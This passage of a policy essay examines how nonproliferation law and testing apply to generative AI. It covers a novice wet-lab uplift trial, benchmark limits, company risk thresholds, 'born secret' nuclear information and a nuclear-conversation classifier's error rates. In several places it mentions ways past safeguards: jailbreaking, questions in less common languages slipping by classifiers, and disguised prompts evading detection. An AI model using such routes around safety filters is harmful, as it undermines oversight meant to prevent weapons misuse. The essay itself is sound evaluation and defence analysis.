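# AI and weapons nonproliferation: what governments must assess about generative models, who should assess it, and what should follow

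## How weapons controls work and where AI models fit

Nonproliferation policy aims to stop nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the missiles and other systems that deliver them, from spreading to more states or groups. Officials usually add radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and call the four types CBRN weapons. Governments pursue nonproliferation through treaties, inspections, export controls and criminal law. They created nearly all of these measures before 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and brought generative models into general use. A generative model is an AI system that produces text, code, images or molecular designs from patterns learned in training, and some of this output is relevant to making weapons.

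A weapons program needs materials, equipment, people and knowledge, and some of these are easier to control than others. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a store of chemicals, and customs officers can stop a machine at a port. People are harder to control because a trained chemist may change employer or country. Knowledge is harder still because it spreads through conversation, journals and files. Generative models mostly provide knowledge, which governments have always had the least control over.

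### The treaties and Resolution 1540

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help other states make them "in any way". All other members agree not to make the weapons or seek help in making them, and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. These inspections, and the accounting of nuclear material behind them, are called nuclear safeguards. By May 2023, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. The ban on helping other states "in any way" covers advice as well as uranium, but the treaty applies safeguards only to nuclear material.

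The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they hold. It too has an inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which checks private chemical plants as well as military sites.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. It forbids states to develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer or use weapons based on germs or toxins, according to the summary in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2023) by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's secretariat in Geneva. The members' annual meeting lasts three days, according to the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026). CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's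 meetings, accepts the common criticism that the convention is weak because it lacks an institutional structure and formal verification, but adds that biological weapons have not spread over half a century in the way many commentators feared. The lack of inspectors still matters for AI because most of the worry about chatbots concerns biology, and no inspectorate exists in that field to assess the risk.

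All three treaties bind states. In April 2004 the Security Council addressed "non-state actors", meaning individuals and groups that act without a state's lawful authority, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004), which binds every government. Ahlström's study *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* traces this change of outlook to the attacks of 11 September 2001, although a religious sect had already used nerve agent in Tokyo in 1995. States must give such actors no support, outlaw their attempts to get the weapons, and keep effective controls over "related materials", including physical protection, border checks and export controls. Enforcement is weak, since the committee that follows the resolution neither investigates nor prosecutes, and it prescribes no list of goods to control, according to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution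 1540 (2004)*.

The resolution defines "related materials" as materials, equipment and technology that could be used for the design, development, production or use of these weapons and that are covered by a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list. A government could therefore bring AI models under its duty to control exports by putting them on its own list, but the resolution does not require it to.

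### Lists, licenses and export law

Exporting states draw up many of these lists together in supplier groups, which are informal bodies not established by treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles. Members agree on the entries, then each member writes them into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. Some states outside the groups object that the lists discriminate against them.

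A control list catalogues items by technical description. If a company's industrial pump matches an entry, the company must name the buyer and the purpose and get a license, which is a government's permission for that sale, before it ships the pump. An end-use control can apply to items that are not on a list. For example, the seller of an unlisted laboratory freezer needs a license if it knows that the freezer will go to a weapons program. Under US law, an engineer in Ohio who gives controlled pump drawings to a foreign colleague in the same office has exported them. This is called a deemed export. The US Commerce Department, which runs the American system for most dual-use goods (those with both civilian and weapons applications), can also send a company a letter, known as an is-informed letter, saying that a specific transfer needs a license.

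Deemed exports show that export law already covers knowledge. In *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN*, Stewart (2024) noted that technical assistance with weapons and dual-use technology is itself export-controlled. He suggested that a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM) could therefore put its provider in breach by giving such help to a foreign national. However, US rules generally don't restrict published information, and much of what a chatbot can relate comes from published text.

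### Weights and model safeguards

A developer trains a model by running large amounts of data through a network and adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are close enough to the wanted ones. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, so controlling a model means controlling its weights. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers use it through a service such as ChatGPT. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as one in Meta's Llama series. Fine-tuning is further training on specialized data, which adjusts the weights for a particular task. It takes far less data than the original training but still requires curated examples and coding skill (Bajema, 2024, *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation*).

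Model safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules that limit what users obtain. Developers train a model to refuse by having people rate its answers, and many add a classifier, a second model that checks text for forbidden content. Stewart describes a chatbot starting to answer, then deleting its own text after the classifier flags it. Classifiers rely on examples mostly in widely spoken languages, so they may miss a question in a less common one. Determined users can also word their requests to get past a refusal, which is called jailbreaking. The developer of a closed model can watch for this and fix the weakness. With an open-weight model, the user decides whether to run a classifier and can also change the weights.

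### Why the controls fit models badly

Controls on goods depend on the goods being scarce and countable. If uranium goes missing from a store, the inventory records will show a shortfall. An AI model's weights are a file, and copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. A government can require a license before a developer shares the weights, or require the developer to guard its servers, but once the file is public, officials have no shipment to stop.

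Control lists also depend on makers knowing what their products do. A pump company knows its pump's capacity before shipping the first one, but AI developers learn much of what a model can do by trying it. Bajema points out that language models, trained to predict the next word, turned out to do many useful things that some of their developers had never predicted, and that a general model tends to improve across all its capabilities at once. The technical description in a list entry would therefore have to come from testing, which may need to be repeated for each new version.

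End-use controls assume that the seller can learn something about the buyer, but a popular chatbot has millions of users. Nearly all of them are lawful, and many have good reason to ask about toxins or reactors. Stewart argued for restrictions in proportion to the gain. He would mostly let a model outline a production process in general terms, because books and websites probably do so already. He also noted that existing filters hinder researchers who study proliferation, and suggested letting vetted groups bypass them. This would create an export-control problem if a group included foreign nationals.

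Bajema emphasizes private ownership most among the difficulties of controlling AI. Governments drove the development of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and could regulate them from the top down. Companies lead in AI, the technology is not dangerous in itself, and heavy constraints could sacrifice its benefits and weaken the United States against its rivals. This contrast is sound for nuclear weapons but overdrawn for chemical and biological weapons. Chemical plants are mostly private, yet international inspectors enter them, and biotechnology is also a commercial industry. AI is different because a few firms hold both the product and most of the evidence about what it can do.

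### Chatbots, design tools and hands-on skill

"AI" in these debates covers at least two kinds of product. A general-purpose chatbot is trained on vast amounts of internet text and will discuss nearly anything, free or for a small fee. A specialized biological or chemical design tool is trained on scientific data, such as protein structures, to predict the properties of molecules or propose new ones. In *Revolution or Evolution*, a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Bajema, Zarka and Ly (2025) draw a similar line between general generative systems and narrow predictive ones built on curated, often proprietary data. They concede that the line is blurring. AlphaFold 3, a program from the AI company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, combines both approaches.

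Chatbots and design tools help different people. A chatbot can explain the basics to someone who lacks them, while a design tool is useful mainly to people who already know what to ask of it and have a laboratory in which to test the result. Such help is called uplift, meaning the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with a model, compared with the same person using other available means. Bajema and colleagues use "uplift" for novices and "raising the ceiling" for cases where AI extends what experts or states can do. Model safeguards also suit chatbots better, because a person talking to a chatbot often reveals a purpose that a filter can catch, whereas someone who enters a protein sequence into a design tool reveals very little.

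Knowledge is only part of what a weapons program needs. The Vienna paper divides such a program into research and development, acquisition, production, weaponization and delivery, and finds AI most useful in research and development, where much of the work is done on computers. AI cannot supply uranium or plutonium. In biology, the later stages have so few civilian counterparts that little relevant data exists for a model to learn from. Weapons programs also depend on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. Many of the experts interviewed thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers.

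From this the paper concludes that AI's effect on proliferation has so far been evolutionary rather than revolutionary. It adds that most groups that want to do harm stick to methods they know, and that conventional weapons are easier to get and to control. The study, funded by a US defense agency, drew on a year of interviews, a survey and a workshop with specialists, chosen largely because they advise governments. This method was reasonable given how few historical cases exist, but it yields informed opinion about what a novice could do, not observations of novices. Stewart had already seen where that opinion might be wrong. A user who uploads pictures or log files from a failed step and asks for a diagnosis gets help more like a supervisor's than a textbook's. Experiments are needed to show whether such help can substitute for practice, and researchers have since tested this with novices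 in a laboratory.

Official views had shifted before that. In November 2023 the State Department's International Security Advisory Board judged that AI was "likely to lower barriers" to biological and chemical weapons, but noted that the US government had no consensus on how to approach the risk, as Nextgov reported in *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster*. Bajema's primer, published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in December 2024, called the early assessments overblown. Written for officials who knew very little about AI, it explained why models invent plausible falsehoods, why open models pose a separate problem for regulators and, in an appendix, how to sign up for a chatbot. It also stated that no reliable benchmarks existed for a model's capacity to help with these weapons, which left its reassurance no better supported than the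 earlier alarm. Nine months later, the Vienna paper still asked governments to support a baseline across many frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) and to test them often, and it warned that its own assessment could change quickly.

Testing alone does not settle policy, because a result can mean very different things. A government has to ask what the evaluators assessed, who they were, and what followed. A chatbot's score on written questions about viruses is weak evidence of how much it would help a beginner at a laboratory bench, and a test with safeguards switched on is weak evidence of what the same weights can do without them. The developer knows its product best and has most to lose from a bad result. Bajema found that companies hired outside experts to attack their models under nondisclosure agreements, then published only a broad overview, with no guarantee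 that anyone had fixed the faults. A state laboratory can draw on classified knowledge but needs access to the model. A finding may show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government requires stronger protections. It may lead to a license requirement or a delayed release, or the model may be released unchanged.

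## Biology: the laboratory trial of novices with chatbots

Until 2026, public evidence on whether chatbots help people make biological weapons came mainly from written tests and specialists' opinions. The few studies that had observed people doing laboratory work were small or short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger study, in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks in a laboratory, about half of them with chatbots. The researchers counted how many could do the kind of work needed to build a virus.

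### How the trial worked

Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average except in access to chatbots, so the researchers could attribute a large gap in results to the chatbots. The models ran without safety classifiers, which might otherwise have hidden some of their abilities.

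The tasks followed the outline of viral reverse genetics, in which scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure tiny volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, join pieces of DNA, produce a virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The researchers picked a harmless virus and unrelated materials for the separate tasks, so nobody practiced making a pathogen. They told participants the goal of each task but left them to find a method and choose materials from an inventory that included useless ones. Participants could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

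Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the number of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, joining DNA and producing virus. This stopped them from choosing a more striking measure afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, funded part of the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the blind scoring left them little room to influence the outcome.

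### What the researchers found

Five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) and four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core tasks. The counts for the separate tasks, calculated from the rates and ratios that Hong and colleagues report, vary more.

| Task | Completed with internet only (of 76) | Completed with internet and chatbots (of 77) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 59 | 63 |
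| Growing cells (core) | 42 | 53 |
| Joining DNA (core) | 14 | 12 |
| Producing virus (core) | 9 | 14 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 |
| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 |

The widest gap was in growing cells. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% cutoff for significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant, with 51 of 64 chatbot users succeeding against 40 of 64 in the other group. Across the whole trial, chatbot users succeeded at this task about six days sooner. This is some evidence that chatbots helped, but the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that at least one result would look significant by luck.

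Chatbot users also got further before they failed. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and the chatbot group was ahead at 21 of them. The chatbots helped least with joining DNA, where they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with chatbots made their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

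Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone handle cells probably conveys more of the tacit skill than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, chatbot users became less convinced that the chatbots were helping them, while people without chatbots became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. Stewart had expected that users could upload pictures of a failed step and get a diagnosis. In the trial, 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image, and those who uploaded more images did no better at growing cells.

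### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift can be measured as a difference or a ratio. If p₀ is a person's chance of success without the model and p₁ the chance with it, the difference is p₁ − p₀, in percentage points, and the ratio is p₁ / p₀. For the core tasks in the trial, the success rate was 5.2% with the model and 6.6% without it, a difference of −1.4 points and a ratio of 0.79.

Both figures rest on nine successes, so they are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points for the difference and from 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio. Both intervals include a true doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%.

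The researchers had expected more participants to succeed. When they chose the size of the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group would finish, or about 14 and 31 people. Specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 12% and 27%, or about 9 and 21 people. The trial was large enough to detect gaps of that size, but the tasks were much harder than the researchers and forecasters had expected.

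Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues calculated it after the trial using odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. If chatbots truly doubled the odds, raising success from 6.6% (five people) to about 12% (nine or ten), the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting the improvement. If they tripled the odds, raising success to about 17% (thirteen people), the chance was about 73%.

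The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots multiply the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means that, given the model's assumptions, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range. (The upper limit matches that of the earlier ratio by coincidence.) They also estimated an 85.5% probability that chatbots help at all. This analysis deserves less weight than the registered result because the researchers devised it after the fact, and it concerns a single task, which is only a small part of making a virus. Its most useful result is the upper limit, which makes a very large average effect from mid-2025 chatbots unlikely.

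A ratio means little without the starting probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a model multiplies everyone's chance of completing a weapon by 1.4. A novice's chance might rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1.4 in 1,000, or 0.04 percentage points, while a trained team's rises from 50% to 70%, or 20 points. The model would then lead to four more successes if 10,000 such novices tried, and two more if ten such teams did.

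The number of extra successes is therefore the number of people who try multiplied by the difference in success rate. In reality, the ratio would vary. A trained team has less to learn, but it can also recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question, which many novices in the trial could not do. Hong and colleagues measured only novices, so their ratio of 1.4 cannot be used for the teams in the example.

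Laboratory skill is also only one of the obstacles to an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### What other kinds of evidence leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers can run one within days of finishing a model, and for years models scored poorly, which gave some reassurance. That ended in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). METR is a research group that tests AI models, and one of its researchers worked on the trial.

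Some researchers give benchmark questions to people instead, with and without a model to help them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had chatbots with novices who had only the internet. Across eight sets of on-screen tasks, the chatbot users were 4.16 times as accurate, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). This ratio and the one from the laboratory trial measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues scored answers, which a chatbot can supply whole, while Hong and colleagues scored living cells and finished DNA, which participants had to produce by hand.

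The form of the questions matters too. *LABBench2* (2026) is a harder successor to an established biology benchmark, with open-ended answers and tasks that require finding or reading files. Accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model, so the older format had overstated the models' ability. Experts also write most benchmark questions in technical language that a novice would not know how to use.

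Newer benchmarks test whether a model can do work by itself. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gave AI agents, which are models that can use software and carry out several steps in a row, tasks that combine biology with programming. Leading models matched or beat human experts, and one also wrote and ran a procedure that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA. The main reason for doubting novice uplift is that a chatbot cannot supply manual skill. A robot can replace some of that skill, though somebody must still own, supply and maintain it.

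In expert red-teaming, a less formal method, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge the results. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the US research institute RAND, concluded from such examples that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. An expert can recognize a subtle error or an unusually useful hint that an automatic score would miss. However, the method has no comparison group and does not show how often a less knowledgeable user would get the same help or manage to act on it.

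OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 suggest improvements to a standard procedure for copying DNA. Professionals carried out the suggestions over several rounds of experiments, and the procedure's efficiency rose 79-fold. The project did not measure help with a weapon, but it shows that a model can be useful to skilled people, whom the trial of novices did not study.

Trials measure how a person and a model perform together, which is closest to what uplift means, but they are slow. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for leading biology benchmarks, so METR considers the shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early October 2026, and *Artificial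 intelligence and biosecurity*, published in September, still relied on the mid-2025 result for hands-on work.

METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using benchmarks for the models released in between. If a later trial showed that a closed model was more dangerous than expected, its developer could tighten the safeguards. This would not work for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot take back copies people have already downloaded.

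The trial also left out several obstacles that a real attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or hide what they were doing. They practiced separate tasks without combining them into a complete project. The completion rates therefore overstate how likely a real attacker would be to succeed. But the rules also barred participants from studying outside the sessions, and eight weeks is a short time to learn laboratory work, so a determined person could do better. Trials of expert teams would fill the largest gap, but METR expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, success in new research is harder to define, and the work would need closer oversight.

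### From evidence to company thresholds

The trial had no direct legal or commercial consequence. The models that participants started with were already on the market, the result came out six months after the last session, and developers base release decisions on their own capability thresholds. METR reports that the result surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk.

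Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to people with basic technical training who want to create a known threat. OpenAI must then put stronger safeguards in place before release. Anthropic has a similar threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds, and another, CB-2, for novel weapons.

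In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic stated that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true, because a capable team can get a great deal of help with existing methods and still be unable to make something new. But deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold takes judgment, and Anthropic was judging its own product. The definitions use words such as "meaningful" and "significant" without setting a minimum difference or ratio, so nobody could tell from them whether a ratio of 1.4 would be enough.

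Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026), tried to replace such words with numbers. The team came from Amazon, which develops its own models, and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. They found that company frameworks mostly share the same criteria: whether the user is a non-expert, whether the model gives expert-level instruction, and whether the help is large and reliable enough to result in a weapon. They proposed fixing in advance who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack the test must cover, and how much improvement counts as "material".

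The researchers tested an unreleased frontier model with 527 non-experts, who wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used only the internet, and another had the model from the start. A third group wrote plans without the model and revised them with it on a second day. This design let the researchers measure how much the model helped people create a plan separately from how much it helped them improve one. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

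Under the proposed rule, uplift is material if the model raises at least one score by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale. Both conditions must hold for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet specialists rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level in all four fields, from 19% of the plans in biology to 69% in chemistry. In biology, some participants received expert-level instruction, but their plans were not measurably better. In the laboratory trial, too, the model's knowledge was a poor guide to its user's success. Amazon trained its model further and updated the content filters, then repeated the planning test and found the model below the thresholds.

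Setting criteria in advance is an improvement, because a company cannot redefine "significant" after seeing its results. The specific criteria are more doubtful. The threshold is an absolute increase of a tenth of the scale, so a model that tripled a novice's estimated chance of success from 3% to 9% would not count. Requiring statistical significance also favors small studies, because a developer that tests fewer people is less likely to find a significant effect and so cross the threshold.

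A safer rule would require the upper end of the confidence interval to lie below a stated limit, so that the developer must show that the effect is small. Hong and colleagues' core result would pass this test if the limit were ten percentage points but fail if it were a doubling. Whoever sets the threshold must therefore choose whether to express it as a difference or a ratio, and the choice depends on whether the main worry is a few capable teams or a very large number of novices.

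METR argues that developers should have classifiers for weapons-related content ready before a trial shows that they are needed. Recent ones probably took teams of engineers months to build, so even a good rule requiring safeguards would come too late if developers had not built them yet.

### The dispute over how likely an attack is

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, a commentary that RAND also carries, Hersman and Nelson (2026) take it as settled that AI has lowered the barriers to engineering a pandemic. Their example is a 2023 White House briefing to which Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly. He said a chatbot had given him the recipe.

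Hersman and Nelson mainly object that developers concentrate on one scenario, the lone terrorist with a virus. They want separate tests for chemical weapons, explosives and germs that do not spread from person to person, and more attention to states and organized groups. They propose joint teams with security clearances, because companies lack the secret intelligence to judge these threats and governments lack the companies' data on models and suspicious users.

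The best reply is that Casagrande was an expert, so his test tubes show what a chatbot could tell an expert. The hard part was the assembly, which the example left as a condition ("if properly assembled"). Six days after the commentary appeared, Hong and colleagues reported that most novices could not complete three simplified tasks in eight weeks, with or without a chatbot. This weakens the claim that the barriers have fallen for everyone, but not the call for broader testing, which Gupta and colleagues' results support. They found the clearest uplift in radiological weapons, which a company that tested only biology would have missed.

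Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, take the opposite view of the danger. Both have long worked on US policy against chemical and biological weapons. They object that imagined AI attacks draw attention away from real ones, such as Russia's use of a chemical agent in Ukraine. They trace this pattern to the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when people without weapons expertise spread untested scenarios and officials built policy on them. Since then the government has closed or shrunk many of the offices whose specialists could have corrected such stories. Spreading the same money over more hypothetical weapons, they argue, weakens the defenses against existing ones. They accept that the worry about AI may be valid but don't want it to displace known threats until there is a threat assessment or a decision framework that goes beyond proof of concept.

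Past weapons programs support their view to a considerable extent. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies those programs, told George Mason University (2022) that they had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. In the Active Site trial, a small modern example, the specialists' forecasts of success were several times too high.

The weakness in Arnold and Mauroni's position is that the record of past attacks predates these models. If AI does remove an obstacle, the record will show it only after somebody has succeeded. Unlikely events can also justify spending if their consequences would be very large, and safeguards take months to build. Experiments can test a scenario without waiting for an attack, and the trial and the threshold study are early attempts to produce the kind of evidence that Arnold and Mauroni ask for. So far the results support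 their position on novices with mid-2025 chatbots, but do not settle the question for trained teams or later models.

The calculation also requires an estimate of how many capable people would try, which no laboratory trial can supply. That estimate has to come from intelligence work and the record of past attempts. The University of Maryland has a database of such attempts by non-state groups, but the US government stopped funding it in 2024. Arnold and Mauroni report that the team still collects data but can no longer afford to maintain the database.

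## Nuclear weapons: testing models against classified knowledge

The laboratory trial of novices used ordinary biology, so the researchers could choose the tasks, score the results and publish both. A developer cannot do the same for nuclear weapons design, because whoever grades a model's answers has to know the correct ones, and US law makes many of those secret. The testing therefore fell to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile and works against proliferation.

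### Restricted Data

According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or removed from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment anyone works it out, inside or outside government, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them.

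*AI “Born Secret”?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, argues that this doctrine could apply to AI models. Its main precedent dates from 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining the hydrogen bomb. Morland had worked from interviews and public information. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it brought together concepts that nobody had disclosed together before, and a judge temporarily blocked it. A language model also combines scattered public text, so its answer might be Restricted Data even if every document in its training data was public.

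Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that courts would hold a developer liable for such an answer, which seems too confident. The 1979 order was preliminary and does not bind other courts. The criminal penalties also require intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that someone will use the information to do so. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court could infer this from a developer's own published warnings about weapons risks, but that reading would punish the companies that are most open about them. Federal regulations (eCFR) also require the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to determine in writing whether information that private persons generate without a government contract is Restricted Data, and neither may delegate the decision. A chatbot's answer might therefore be secret before any official has seen it, while nobody at the company can be certain that it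 is.

Without access to secret information, a developer's staff cannot write a reliable answer key, and officials who have the key cannot share all of the results. If a model proposes five versions of a component and an official tells the developer that the third would work, the official has disclosed a secret. Saying that all five are wrong would also reveal information, because it rules them out. Officials can more safely share coarse findings, such as which topics need closer monitoring, but these are much less useful to a developer than scores from a biology benchmark.

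Zhang and Henderson ask the government to set clear thresholds and explain how developers should test for the problem. Private conversations with officials may be enough for a few large companies, but smaller ones lack those contacts. They also think the Act may override state laws on nuclear information, including parts of a California bill that failed in 2024. If so, states could do little to fill a gap in federal testing.

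### From secret tests to a shared classifier

The NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* revealed the work that November. Officials tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of the model in a top secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The pilot later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so outsiders do not know how much a weapons builder could learn from the models, or whether the NNSA compared that with what a person could find elsewhere. After the pilot, the agency tested successive Claude models and gave feedback, an Anthropic official told WIRED in an article that Briefly reposted as *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*.

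After a year of red-teaming, the two sides started work on a classifier that would flag worrying nuclear conversations. Anthropic describes how they did it:

1. NNSA officials drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with the company.
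2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that works in real time.
3. Using example prompts from the NNSA, the staff generated hundreds of test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels were right. Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

An indicator can describe a suspicious question without containing the answer, just as a customs officer can work from a list of suspicious purchases without knowing how to build a centrifuge. The invented prompts solved a separate problem. Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so it could not simply hand their conversations to a weapons agency.

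Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear*. Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted that it therefore labeled the other 5.2% of the nuclear weapons prompts as benign.

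These numbers are enough to reconstruct the test roughly. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the share of harmful prompts multiplied by the miss rate of 0.052 must equal the overall error rate of 0.038. That share is therefore about 0.73. In a set of 300 prompts, about 219 would be harmful, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 81 would be harmless.

The test set's mix of prompts is very different from real traffic, where hardly any conversations are dangerous. A classifier that flagged every prompt would have been 73% accurate on the test set, while one that never flagged anything would be almost perfectly accurate on real traffic. The 96% figure therefore means little without the detection and false-alarm rates.

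### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose, using invented figures, that users hold 1,000,000 conversations on nuclear subjects in a month and 100 of them are dangerous. A classifier that detects 94.8% of dangerous conversations would catch about 95. The number of false alarms depends on how often it flags the other 999,900.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Dangerous conversations caught | Share of alarms that are real |
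|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 3.6% | 35,996 | 95 | 0.3% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of only 1%, a reviewer would read about 106 flagged conversations to find one that was dangerous. This happens even when the classifier is working properly, because harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by 10,000 to 1.

The absence of false positives in the test does not rule this out. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of no false alarms on 81 harmless prompts is (1 − f)⁸¹, which stays above 5% until f reaches about 3.6%. By the usual 5% standard, the test is compatible with any rate up to 3.6%, the bottom row of the table. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.01%, Anthropic would have needed about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

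Even the limit of 3.6% holds only for conversations like the test prompts, which were clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Real conversations proved more complex. Anthropic took the clean result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events.

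Anthropic dealt with false alarms through a second check, in which a system summarizes several flagged conversations together, which gives it more context. In the invented example, a second check that cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept every real one would cut 9,999 false alarms to about 100, and roughly half of the remaining alarms would be real. Combining imperfect filters can therefore be useful even when one alone would produce more alarms than reviewers could handle. Anthropic did not publish error rates for either stage on real traffic.

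The company's example of a successful detection involved its own red-teamers, who entered deliberately worrying prompts without knowing that the classifier was running. The classifier flagged the prompts. This shows that it worked outside the test, but a person who disguised the purpose of a question would be harder to catch. The classifier was also experimental at that time and monitored only a percentage of Claude's traffic.

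Anthropic offered to share the approach, a way to find suspicious users, with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. The approach would flag the same questions whether the model's answers were useful or worthless, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model provides uplift. The NNSA's evidence on uplift remains secret.

### The ATOMIC Act

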